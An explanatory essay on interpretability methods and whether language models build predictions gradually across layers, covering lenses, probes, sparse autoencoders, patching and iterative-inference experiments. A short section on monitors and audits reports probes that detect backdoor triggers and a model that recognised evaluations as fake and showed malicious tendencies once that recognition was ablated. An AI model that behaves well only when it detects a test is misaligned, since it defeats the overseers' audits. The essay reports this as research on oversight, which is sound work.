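# Whether Language Models Really Refine Concepts Layer by Layer

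## What a layerwise story claims and how layers are read

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. The model processes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes the numbers it receives from the previous one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings, have written many accounts of what happens across these layers. A layerwise story is an account of how a concept or a prediction forms and changes from one layer to the next.

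Given the prompt "The capital of the country that makes champagne is", a good model continues with "Paris", although the prompt mentions neither Paris nor France. The usual story is that the model forms "France" in its middle layers and "Paris" some layers later. A researcher who decodes the model's internal state into words after every layer might find apparent support for this story, with stray fragments in the earliest layers, then "France" for several layers, then "Paris". This example is invented, but the literature has many like it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and read "spider" in its middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

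The layerwise story is appealing partly because a person would reason aloud in the same order, which is also a reason to be suspicious of it. A just-so story is an explanation that fits the observations but that nobody has tested in a way it could have failed. A column of decoded words, with "France" below "Paris", is not yet such a test.

### The residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma-3-4B, the open Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, examined, each vector has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the update, which in simplified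 notation is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector at one token position after l layers, aₗ is the output of the next layer's attention, and mₗ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information between token positions, and only in one direction: a position can draw on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The MLP works on each position separately, and it often does the work of recalling facts. It reads the stream after attention has written to it, so mₗ depends on hₗ + aₗ. Writing out all the steps for a model of 34 layers gives

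h₃₄ = h₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a₃₃ + m₃₃)

where h₀ encodes the input token itself. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

At the top the model normalises h₃₄, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = U · norm(h₃₄)

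The score for "Paris" measures how far the normalised vector points along the row for "Paris", and a final step converts all the scores into probabilities. Barez and colleagues note that, for any fixed input, normalisation roughly multiplies everything by one common factor. The score for "Paris" is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each attention and MLP output, and a researcher can report how much each layer added.

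This design makes it easy to imagine gradual refinement. Every intermediate state has the same length as the final one and belongs to the same running total, so it seems natural to turn the earlier states into words, as the model does with the last one, and read them as drafts. Each layer also adds to the existing state instead of starting afresh, which resembles editing.

But the fact that the residual stream is a running sum does not make its early states drafts of the final one. A bank balance is also a running sum, and January's balance is not a rough estimate of December's. Each aₗ and mₗ is a nonlinear function of what earlier layers wrote, so a layer can write intermediate results to the stream that never resemble the answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the residual stream has no built-in axes, so each layer may store a concept along whatever direction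 suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

Short versions of the champagne story also tend to leave out that every token position has its own stream. "France" might appear at the word "champagne" and "Paris" at the final "is", in which case attention has to move information between the two positions before "France" can affect "Paris". Zahedi and colleagues found that when Gemma-3-4B was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, but at the last token only from layer 23.

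### The instruments

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's techniques by whether the researcher only looks at a model's internal state or also changes it. Researchers learn what the model represents by looking at the state, and what it uses by changing the state and watching the output.

The quickest way to read a layer is with a lens, which translates a middle-layer state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, as if the model had to answer at that layer, while the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first correct for how each layer encodes information. Lenses need no labelled examples, which explains much of their popularity. However, they return words for any state, even one whose content has no one-word name. Ordinary lenses also rank single tokens, so they show only part of a longer concept.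 Gurnee and colleagues, for example, saw "blackmail" appear as "black". Common names such as "France" and "Paris" are usually single tokens, so the champagne prompt is an easy case for the method.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property in a model's internal states. To build one for the champagne case, a researcher would collect many prompts that imply France and many that imply other countries, record the state at, say, layer 15, and fit a linear formula that separates the two groups. High accuracy on new prompts means that the information is present at layer 15 in an easily extracted form, but not that layer 16 uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies France in the examples, such as wine. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses, and advise comparing each with a probe fitted to random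 labels, since a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise.

Probes require the researcher to name the property beforehand. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a direction, each α measures how strongly that direction is active, and for any given input nearly all the α's are zero. The dictionary is large because a model may represent far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, by letting the concepts overlap slightly. Researchers call a direction that stands for one concept a feature. They usually choose its name by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name is a human judgement made after the dictionary is learned. A standard SAE covers only one layer, so "France" features at layers 12 and 20 come from separately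 learned dictionaries, and researchers have to argue that the two correspond.

Activation patching changes the state, using two prompts and three runs of the model. Lincroft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and then the same sentence with the Colosseum in place of the tower. They ran the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the state at the end of "Colosseum" after layer 20 with the state from the word "Tower" at the same layer. The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so that single vector was enough to redirect the answer for this pair of prompts. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third in the transplanted state, but the patch replaced the whole state at once, so the experiment doesn't show which part of it changed the answer. Researchers can also make narrower edits, exchanging only the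 part of the state that lies along one word's direction.

Ablation removes something to see what the model loses. For a direction w of length one, the researcher subtracts the state's component along it, replacing h with h − (h·w)w. For a single neuron, the researcher can set its value to zero, set it to its average, or fill in the value it takes on another prompt, which is called resampling. The result can depend on which method is used. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero cut the correct option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz filled in the values that the selected neurons took on other capital questions, the lead hardly moved. Those values were nearly constant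 across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on a steady signal from these neurons, with no sign that they held information about any particular capital. Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

### Three claims in one story

"The model forms 'France' in its middle layers and then 'Paris'" runs together three claims, each stronger than the one before:

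(a) something readable changes across the layers;

(b) what a researcher reads at successive layers is one and the same concept;

(c) the model computes the later reading from the earlier one.

Readings are the right kind of evidence for (a), but one picture of one prompt is not enough. The champagne prompt has at least nine tokens, so a 34-layer model produces more than three hundred states, and a top-ten list for each gives "France" about three thousand places to appear. The reading therefore needs a comparison. "France" should rank well above "Italy" on the champagne prompt, and the order should reverse when the prompt asks about prosecco. Trends across layers also need comparison with a null model, such as the same network with random weights. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority of other agents, makes a careful comparison of this kind. It reads the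 unspoken middle entity of a two-step question at the last token of the prompt, and counts a hit when part of the entity's name is among the top 100 tokens, in vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144. It then subtracts the hit rate of a control entity and averages over a band of layers fixed in advance, always excluding the final layer because that layer is simply the output.

If "France" passes at layers 12, 16 and 20, that does not establish that the same concept is present at all three. Zahedi and colleagues compared the direction that the logit lens assigns to a word with the one that the Jacobian lens assigns to it. The average cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. In the lower layers, the two lenses therefore assign "France" almost unrelated directions. The word's role can also differ by position.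 At "champagne" it may record where the drink comes from, while at the final "is" it may be a wrong candidate for the next word, soon to be replaced by the right one. The second role is plausible because when Gemma-3-4B got such questions wrong, it usually named the state or country, or repeated the city, instead of giving the capital.

To establish (b), a researcher would need a rule for matching directions between layers, fixed on other prompts about France (the Eiffel Tower, say) and then applied unchanged to champagne. An intervention would help more. If "France" at layer 16 is the same thing that was there at layer 12, removing it at layer 12 should weaken it at layer 16. If it comes back at full strength, the later layers rebuilt it from another source, perhaps the word "champagne" itself. A researcher who reads "wine" or "Europe" in a still earlier layer and calls it a vague form of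 "France" needs the same kind of evidence, because related words can appear in sequence without being stages of one changing concept.

The order in which words appear across layers cannot establish (c), which is what most people take the champagne story to mean. A model might have learned a direct link from champagne and capitals to "Paris", while other components write "France" merely because champagne and France often occur together. "France" could then appear before "Paris" without being a step toward it. There is evidence of such shortcuts. On questions about cities outside the United States, Zahedi and colleagues found that the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases.

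The test for (c) is to replace only the "France" component with the one for "Italy" in the middle layers, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the model answers "Rome". Getting "Rome" is stronger evidence than losing "Paris", which any sufficiently disruptive edit might cause. An edit of equal size in a random direction should leave the answer unchanged. The direction for "Italy" might already contain some "Rome", so swapping the countries should also take effect in earlier layers than swapping "Paris" for "Rome" directly. Copying the whole state from a prosecco prompt would be a weaker test, since that state could already include "Rome".

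Even a clean success does not reveal the mechanism. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and counts the Jacobian lens as a method for finding variables. Knowing that the variable "Paris" depends on the variable "France" does not explain how the layers in between look up a capital. Explaining that requires finding a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the task.

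### Monitors and audits

People who check AI systems for safety increasingly work from readings of middle layers. The post *Jacobian lens* on Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 models. Researchers have used both lenses and probes to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used simple linear probes to separate triggered from ordinary inputs in a deliberately backdoored model, scoring over 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. Such an alarm needs little more than (a), provided that the reading still accompanies the danger once the model is in use. Audits often make stronger claims. In Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues read "fake" and "fictional" in the middle layers of a model under test. An auditor who concludes that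 the model behaved well because it recognised the test is making a claim of type (c), and the words alone do not support it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ablated those representations, and in some cases the model then showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before.

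## The view that each layer improves a running guess

Iterative inference is the hypothesis that successive layers of a network make small improvements to one estimate. For the champagne prompt, this would mean that the state at the final "is" holds a forecast of the next token from the early layers on, and that each layer makes the forecast a little better. "France" in the middle layers would be an estimate that is wrong but close to the answer. Layers can add to a running sum without improving an estimate at each step, so supporters of the hypothesis need other evidence. The earliest such evidence comes from networks that classify images.

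### Residual image networks

A residual network, or ResNet, is an image classifier made of blocks that each add their output to a running state, much as the layers of a language model do. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argued that ResNets fit badly with a view many researchers used to hold, that early layers detect edges and later ones detect shapes and then objects. Removing any one layer from VGG, an older 15-layer network without residual connections, raised its error on a ten-class task to about 90%, the same as random guessing. Removing a block from a ResNet usually did little harm, and shuffling the blocks of a 110-layer ResNet raised the error only gradually. If each block built a new kind of representation out of the last one, both changes should have done severe damage.

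Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of neighbouring blocks, which they called a stage, estimates one set of features. The first block in the stage supplies a rough value and the others reduce the error. Their formal condition is

E[aᵏ − A] = 0

where aᵏ is a feature's value after block k, A is the value toward which it converges, and E is the average over inputs. An early estimate may be noisy, but it must not be wrong in a consistent direction. It follows that the output of each block has to average to zero. On 5,000 images, the average error in a 50-layer ResNet stayed close to zero in three of the network's four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage the estimates ran consistently low.

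This test is weaker than it looks because nobody can observe A directly, and if the stage's last output is used in its place, the spread must shrink to zero by the last block. Random steps that average to zero would look much the same. The removal and shuffling experiments are better evidence. Greff and colleagues also limited their claim to refinement within a stage. In a ResNet, a change in the size of the state marks where one stage ends, but a language model's residual stream keeps one size throughout, so its design doesn't show where refining stops and a new representation begins.

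Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training might produce this behaviour. Let F(h) be everything a block adds to the state h, and let L(h) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the network would be if its final classifier read h directly. When F(h) is small, a first-order expansion gives

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h)·∂L/∂h

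The gradient ∂L/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the dot product is negative, the block has moved the state toward lower loss. Applying the same expansion at every block from i onward gives

L(h_N) ≈ L(hᵢ) + Σⱼ Fⱼ(hⱼ)·∂L/∂hⱼ

where h_N is the final state. Training lowers the left-hand side, and the most direct way to lower it is to make every term in the sum negative. Each block then takes something like a step of gradient descent, except that it adjusts the state and leaves the network's weights alone.

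The argument shows that training encourages this pattern but doesn't guarantee it. One block could raise the loss and a later one could more than make up for it. A block could also store an intermediate result in a direction that the classifier ignores, which would leave its term near zero without raising the loss. And the approximation fails when a block makes a large change. So Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's output and the gradient in four kinds of ResNet. It was negative at every block, and more strongly negative in the higher ones. But in two of the four architectures, the first few blocks made very large changes, up to twice the size of the state they received, and removing those blocks ruined the network's performance. They concluded that the lower blocks learn new representations and the higher ones refine them, so even the work that gave the hypothesis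 its mathematics supports it for only part of the network.

If the last block improves an estimate, applying it again should improve the estimate further, so they also applied the last block of a 110-layer ResNet 20 additional times. They scaled down the block's output because the numbers in the state otherwise exploded. The training loss then fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, while the test loss rose. Accuracy went up from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, those where a shift of less than 10% in probability would change the prediction. There were about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images.

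### The same tests on language models

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the gradient measurement on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's output and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, though its size never exceeded 0.05. The vectors had more than eight million components (the states at all 2,048 token positions laid end to end), and only one in twenty pairs of random vectors that long has a cosine below −0.0006, so the alignment is real. But it is a small part of what a layer does. Even at a cosine of 0.05, only a quarter of one percent of the output's squared length lies along the gradient, so most of the output could serve some purpose other than improving the current forecast.

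Belrose and colleagues also deleted the layers of Pythia-6.9B one at a time. Only the first was crucial; deleting any other barely changed the average quality of the predictions. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as related support for iterative inference. In self-repair, later layers often compensate when researchers remove one layer. Both results would follow if many layers pushed the same estimate in the same direction. They would also follow if several layers held copies of the same information, or if most tokens in ordinary text needed few layers and the tokens that needed more had little effect on the average.

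Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) also applied the repetition test to language models in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*. They ran a range of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times over, trying every possible range on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns with two options per question. Accuracy was always below the unmodified model's 68.75%, and for some ranges it fell almost to chance. They then averaged the looped states with the original one, which brought accuracy to 69.53%, compared with 68.51% for random noise of the same size. With averaging, the two Gemma models improved in ten of twelve comparisons, but each gain was smaller than one standard error, and Llama 3 8B improved in only two of five.

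Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why plain repetition fails. If a block of layers g moves the state one full step along a path, running it K times moves the state K steps, far beyond the point that the remaining layers learned to handle. They therefore split the single step into K smaller ones:

hₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/K)·hₖ + (1/K)·g(hₖ)

With a refined version of this rule, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and scores rose or stayed the same for most of the other models and tests. The benefit depends on looping only a few layers. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, looping four middle layers in half-steps raised the average over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82, and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

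These results support the hypothesis less than they first seem to. The smaller steps are meant to reach the same endpoint as the original single step, so a gain suggests that the model can reach that endpoint more accurately, not that further refinement would help. A general routine for improving guesses should not make them worse when applied a second time, but the middle layers of these models do. The limit also appears in models trained to loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examined Ouro, a family of models designed to apply the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B predicted the tokens of mathematics prompts best after four iterations, the number used in its training, and its predictions were worse after two more.

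### Reading the guess at each layer

The experiments so far treat the estimate as an unlabelled vector. Much of the appeal of iterative inference comes from lenses, which seem to show the estimate in words. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post, introduced the logit lens. With Fⱼ now standing for everything that layer j adds, attention and MLP together, the model's true scores can be written from the viewpoint of any layer l as

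scores = U · norm(hₗ + Σⱼ Fⱼ)

where the sum runs over the layers still to come. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

LogitLens(hₗ) = U · norm(hₗ)

On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist saw a rough progression from nonsense to shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then to better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess at a middle layer was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens gave "million" at some layers and ended on a comma, although the text continued with "billion". The model's final output token was often ranked near the top by the middle layers. The input token was almost never the top guess, so nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 converts its input into a prediction almost at once and then refines it.

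The lens may work because a residual layer passes its input on unchanged unless it learns to do otherwise. Models also usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. A network could instead rotate its state at every layer, which would lose no information but would make the lens useless.

Other examples in the post fit this view less well. When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the last layers. The information had been available since the first occurrence, so the model must have carried it in some form that the lens could not decode as a prediction.

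The logit lens also failed on several models. Belrose and colleagues found that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in an extended version that kept the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. It also consistently gave some tokens more probability than the model's final output did. This bias, measured as the divergence between the lens's average output and the model's, was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, a small Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues argued that a rational forecaster's estimates should not drift in a predictable direction, because the forecaster would already have made the correction. They concluded that, with a bias this large, the logit lens's readings cannot be a record of beliefs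 changing as evidence comes in.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ makes up for whatever the missing layers add on average, and the matrix Aₗ translates from the encoding at layer l into the encoding that the unembedding expects. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, so as to minimise

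E[KL(p ‖ q)], where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p is the model's final distribution over tokens v, and q is the distribution computed from the lens's scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when p and q are equal. Because the lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, training does not reward it for predicting better than the model.

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses for models of up to 20 billion parameters, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and got readable predictions where the logit lens had failed. These predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output and became more accurate on average with each layer. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little loss, so the encoding changes slowly from layer to layer. Given the opening words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Pythia-12B made very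 confident predictions in early layers, as if it had memorised the passage. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, questions whose answers settled in later layers tended to be ones the model had taken longer to learn in training. Belrose and colleagues also ran causal tests of the lens, which bear on whether the model uses what the lens shows.

The pattern does not depend on attention either. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures, and again found that predictions improved steadily with depth. In a small Mamba model, however, the early layers decoded to the input token, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. A lens's output at early layers can therefore depend on a design choice that has little to do with how the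 network forms predictions.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the percentage of 204,800 tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first at each layer of a 12-layer model. A selection of layers is enough to show the trend.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
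| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Iterative inference predicts that accuracy rises at each layer, and it does at every layer under the tuned lens and at all but one under the logit lens. The gains under the tuned lens are uneven, with at most one point from each of layers 1 to 4 and more than five from each of layers 7 to 9. *Darkness Visible* also counts the tokens that the tuned lens gets right for the first time at each layer, which total 46.9% of all tokens. Only 39.0% are right at the end, so for about 8% of tokens, the lens gave the correct token at some earlier layer and the model then moved away from it.

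Later layers sometimes make the prediction much less accurate. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues (2023) in which the prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. In three models, the lens readings were most accurate a little before the middle of the network and fell to chance by the final layer. The later layers were still bringing the prediction closer to the model's own output, but that output followed the misleading examples. In the lens results, "refinement" means convergence on the model's final output. The tuned lens is trained to match that output, so some convergence is likely whether or not the prediction becomes more accurate.

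The smooth curves average over many kinds of token, which can hide sudden changes. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used the tuned lens to track the probability of the answer letter the model chose, across five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. In each model the probability stayed low for many layers and then jumped, at similar layers for right and wrong answers. If the layers built up an answer gradually, we would expect hard questions to take noticeably more layers. Wrong answers did tend to settle later, but the correlation was weak, below 0.3 in 80% of cases.

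### Guess, then refine

Lens readings suggest that predictions improve from layer to layer, but they don't show how a layer would improve them. In 2022 Geva and colleagues proposed that each MLP adds a weighted mix of fixed vectors to the residual stream and that each vector raises the scores of certain tokens, so the prediction builds up through many small increases. As Belrose and colleagues recount, multiplying such a vector by the unembedding often gives a recognisable group of words, such as countries or prepositions. Geva and colleagues made GPT-2 Medium's text less toxic by changing the weights on some of these vectors.

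*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) presents the most detailed recent version of the view, under the name "Guess-then-Refine". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as each model predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted the vocabulary by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia and recorded how common the lens's top-ranked token was at every layer.

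In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common in the corpus, which are mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of". Only about a third of the model's final predictions were among those ten. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10% of top tokens in the early layers and roughly four times that share at the end. Gupta and colleagues interpret the early readings as statistical guesses. They argue that a common word is the best guess before the model has gathered much context.

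Most of these guesses change by the final layer. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80% of first-layer guesses among the ten most common tokens differed from the model's final prediction, as did nearly all of those outside the thousand most common. Across the models, the final layer replaced 60% to 80% of early top tokens.

Gupta and colleagues also found that easier predictions became readable earlier. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words like "the" and "a" became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. For correctly recalled facts with three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B's first token emerged at about layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, presumably because earlier tokens make later ones easier to predict, as "New York" does for "City". The result for "the" is hard to interpret because a lens may rank "the" first by default in early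 layers. In that case "the" would seem to emerge early whenever it was the final prediction, even if the early layers had done nothing to predict it. The fact-recall result is less exposed to this problem, since the tokens in names of places and people are rarely among the most common.

Through the lens, the model appeared to answer multiple-choice questions in two steps. The permitted answers (A, B, C and D, or "positive" and "negative") rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network, and the remaining layers settled the choice between them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which does not involve a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question and copied the state at the position where the answer would appear into the same position and layer while the model processed a question from MMLU, an exam with options A to D. The model still answered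 with a letter when they patched an early layer, but when they patched past a certain depth, it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

The patch shows that from some depth onward, the state at the last position determines which kind of answer the model gives. In three of the four models, this depth matched the lens's estimate, which was the first layer where the permitted options filled the top ranks. In Llama3-8B the lens's estimate was too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top tokens. The match in the other three models is good evidence that the lens tracks a real change in the middle of the network.

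The early-layer result is weaker evidence about running guesses. Replacing the whole state at the last position with one from another task did not visibly harm the form of the answer, so any forecast the early layers had built there was not needed. The later layers could reconstruct the right set of options by attending to the exam question, whose states the patch had not changed. We would expect the same outcome if the last position started to collect the options only in the middle layers, with no early guess to improve.

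### Does the early guess belong to the model or the lens?

The most serious objection to Guess-then-Refine concerns the way the tuned lens learns. Suppose that the state at some layer contained no information at all about the next token. The lens would then have to return the same distribution q for every input, and its training loss would be

E[KL(p ‖ q)] = E[Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)] − Σᵥ p̄(v) log q(v)

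where p̄ is the average of the model's output distributions over all inputs. The first part does not depend on q. The second is smallest when q equals p̄. So a perfectly trained lens, given a state that says nothing about the next token, returns the model's average output, and the top of that list is always a very common token. When the state carries some information, the ideal lens returns the average output over all the inputs that lead to that state, which still favours common tokens as long as the information is slight.

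The lens can easily produce this default. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that a single direction in the unembedding encodes the token frequencies of the training text in every model family examined, including Pythia. A constant bₗ along that direction would produce roughly the right distribution whatever the state contained.

Counting only the top token makes the effect larger. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia, but one of them is the top token in a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, because a common word tends to rank first when no rarer word is especially likely. The share would be higher still for predictions based on less information, even if no part of the network were guessing.

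The first-layer state does contain some information about the next token. The most common words each make up at most a few percent of the text ("the" accounts for 4 to 5%), so a lens that always returned the same word would disagree with the final prediction about 90% of the time or more. The observed disagreement rate for common tokens was 80%. This is expected because the first-layer state contains at least the current token, and if that token is "of", "the" is already a good guess for the next one. But a trained decoder's ability to make this guess from the state does not mean that the model has made it.

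Gupta and colleagues anticipated this objection in an appendix. They report that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability in early layers as the model's final output does, and conclude that the lens does not favour common tokens. This does not answer the objection, because a lens that fell back on p̄ would match the model's averages exactly. They also argue that a bias in training would affect every layer, since all the lenses train on the same loss, whereas common tokens dominate only the early layers. But the same pattern would appear if the objection were right, because the fallback matters where the state is uninformative, and later states are more informative.

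Gupta and colleagues give a better reply with their retraining experiment. They trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of the token "the" in the loss cut to a thousandth of its usual value. With weights w(v), the best answer for an empty state changes from p̄(v) to something proportional to w(v)p̄(v). If the loss alone decided the reading, "the" should therefore have dropped from a few percent to a few thousandths of a percent and vanished from the top rank. But it remained the second most frequent top token in the early layers, so something other than its weight in the loss was keeping it there. They conclude that the early states really contain it.

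That conclusion is possible, but the experiment reduced the weight of only one token, "the". The comma, "of", "and" and the other common tokens kept their full weight, so training still rewarded the lens for favouring common tokens as a group. If the lens did this by pushing along the frequency direction that Liu and colleagues describe, it would have raised "the" along with the rest. It could have learned to lower "the" separately, but a short training run might not find that correction. A stronger test would reduce the weight of all the common tokens at once. Another would train a second lens on states shuffled between passages, which carry no information about the passage they are paired with, and report how far the real first-layer readings differ from that baseline.

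The difficulty is clearer in the same appendix's comparison with the logit lens, which has no trained correction. Most of its early readings were tokens outside the thousand most common. In 2020 nostalgebraist had a similar reason to doubt that early layers hold context-free guesses, since the early readings were "weird nonsense like 'Garland'" about as often as they were sensible. Gupta and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the logit lens's well-known failures in early layers, and they are probably right that it decodes those layers badly. But the early guess appears only after a trained map has translated the state, so if the first layer does hold a guess of "the", it does not hold it in the form that the model's unembedding reads.

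Together, the replies weaken the claim that training bias explains everything, but they do not establish that the early layers guess. The remaining interpretation is that first-layer states carry little information about the next token, and that the best possible prediction from them is usually a common word. Calling that prediction the model's guess also implies that later layers start from it, which neither the retrained lens nor the patching experiment tested.

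Models fall back on word frequencies in their final state, where researchers can measure this directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons that push a model's output toward or away from the overall token frequencies, and found that less confident outputs lie closer to those frequencies. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the final state points along their frequency direction. This alignment was strong at the start of a passage, weakened as coherent context built up, and returned when they spliced in an unrelated article. When they shuffled the tokens, it stayed strong throughout. Gupta and colleagues attribute the same strategy to the early layers, but Liu and colleagues observed it only in the final state, where it varied with the amount of useful context. Their method did not test whether it also weakens from one layer to the next, as Guess-then-Refine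 requires.

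## The view that different layers do different jobs in order

On the ordered-stages view, a model's layers carry out different operations in sequence, and later layers work on what earlier ones have produced. Given the champagne prompt, the early layers might join word fragments into "champagne", the middle layers might look up the country and then its capital, and the last layers might turn the result into a choice of next token. "France" would then be an intermediate result, like the 12 someone gets while working out 3 × 4 + 5. Iterative inference instead treats the layers as a long series of corrections to one estimate, which would make "France" a poor estimate of "Paris".

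The two views predict different things. If each layer has its own job, removing a layer or running the layers in the wrong order should do damage, and neighbouring layers should not be able to make up for a missing one. The middle states also need not resemble the output. But the two views can be combined. Greff and colleagues did this for image networks, proposing that blocks refine an estimate within a stage and start on a new representation at the next.

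### The language pipeline in BERT

Language software used to work as a pipeline of separate programs. The first tagged each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and the next worked out the grammar of the sentence. Later ones found names, identified who did what to whom, and matched pronouns with what they refer to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for the same order in BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words and uses the text before and after each word.

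They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the vectors for the words it had to label, so whatever it used from the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. Tenney and colleagues then located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights itself, and the average depth under those weights gave the task's position. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each layer added:

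Δₗ = Score(Pₗ) − Score(Pₗ₋₁)

expected layer = Σₗ l·Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

Here Pₗ is the probe that can use layers 0 to l. The expected layer is roughly the depth at which the probe first classifies a typical example correctly, excluding examples that need no context.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first by both measures, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The general order was the same in the 12-layer version, with each task at about the same relative depth.

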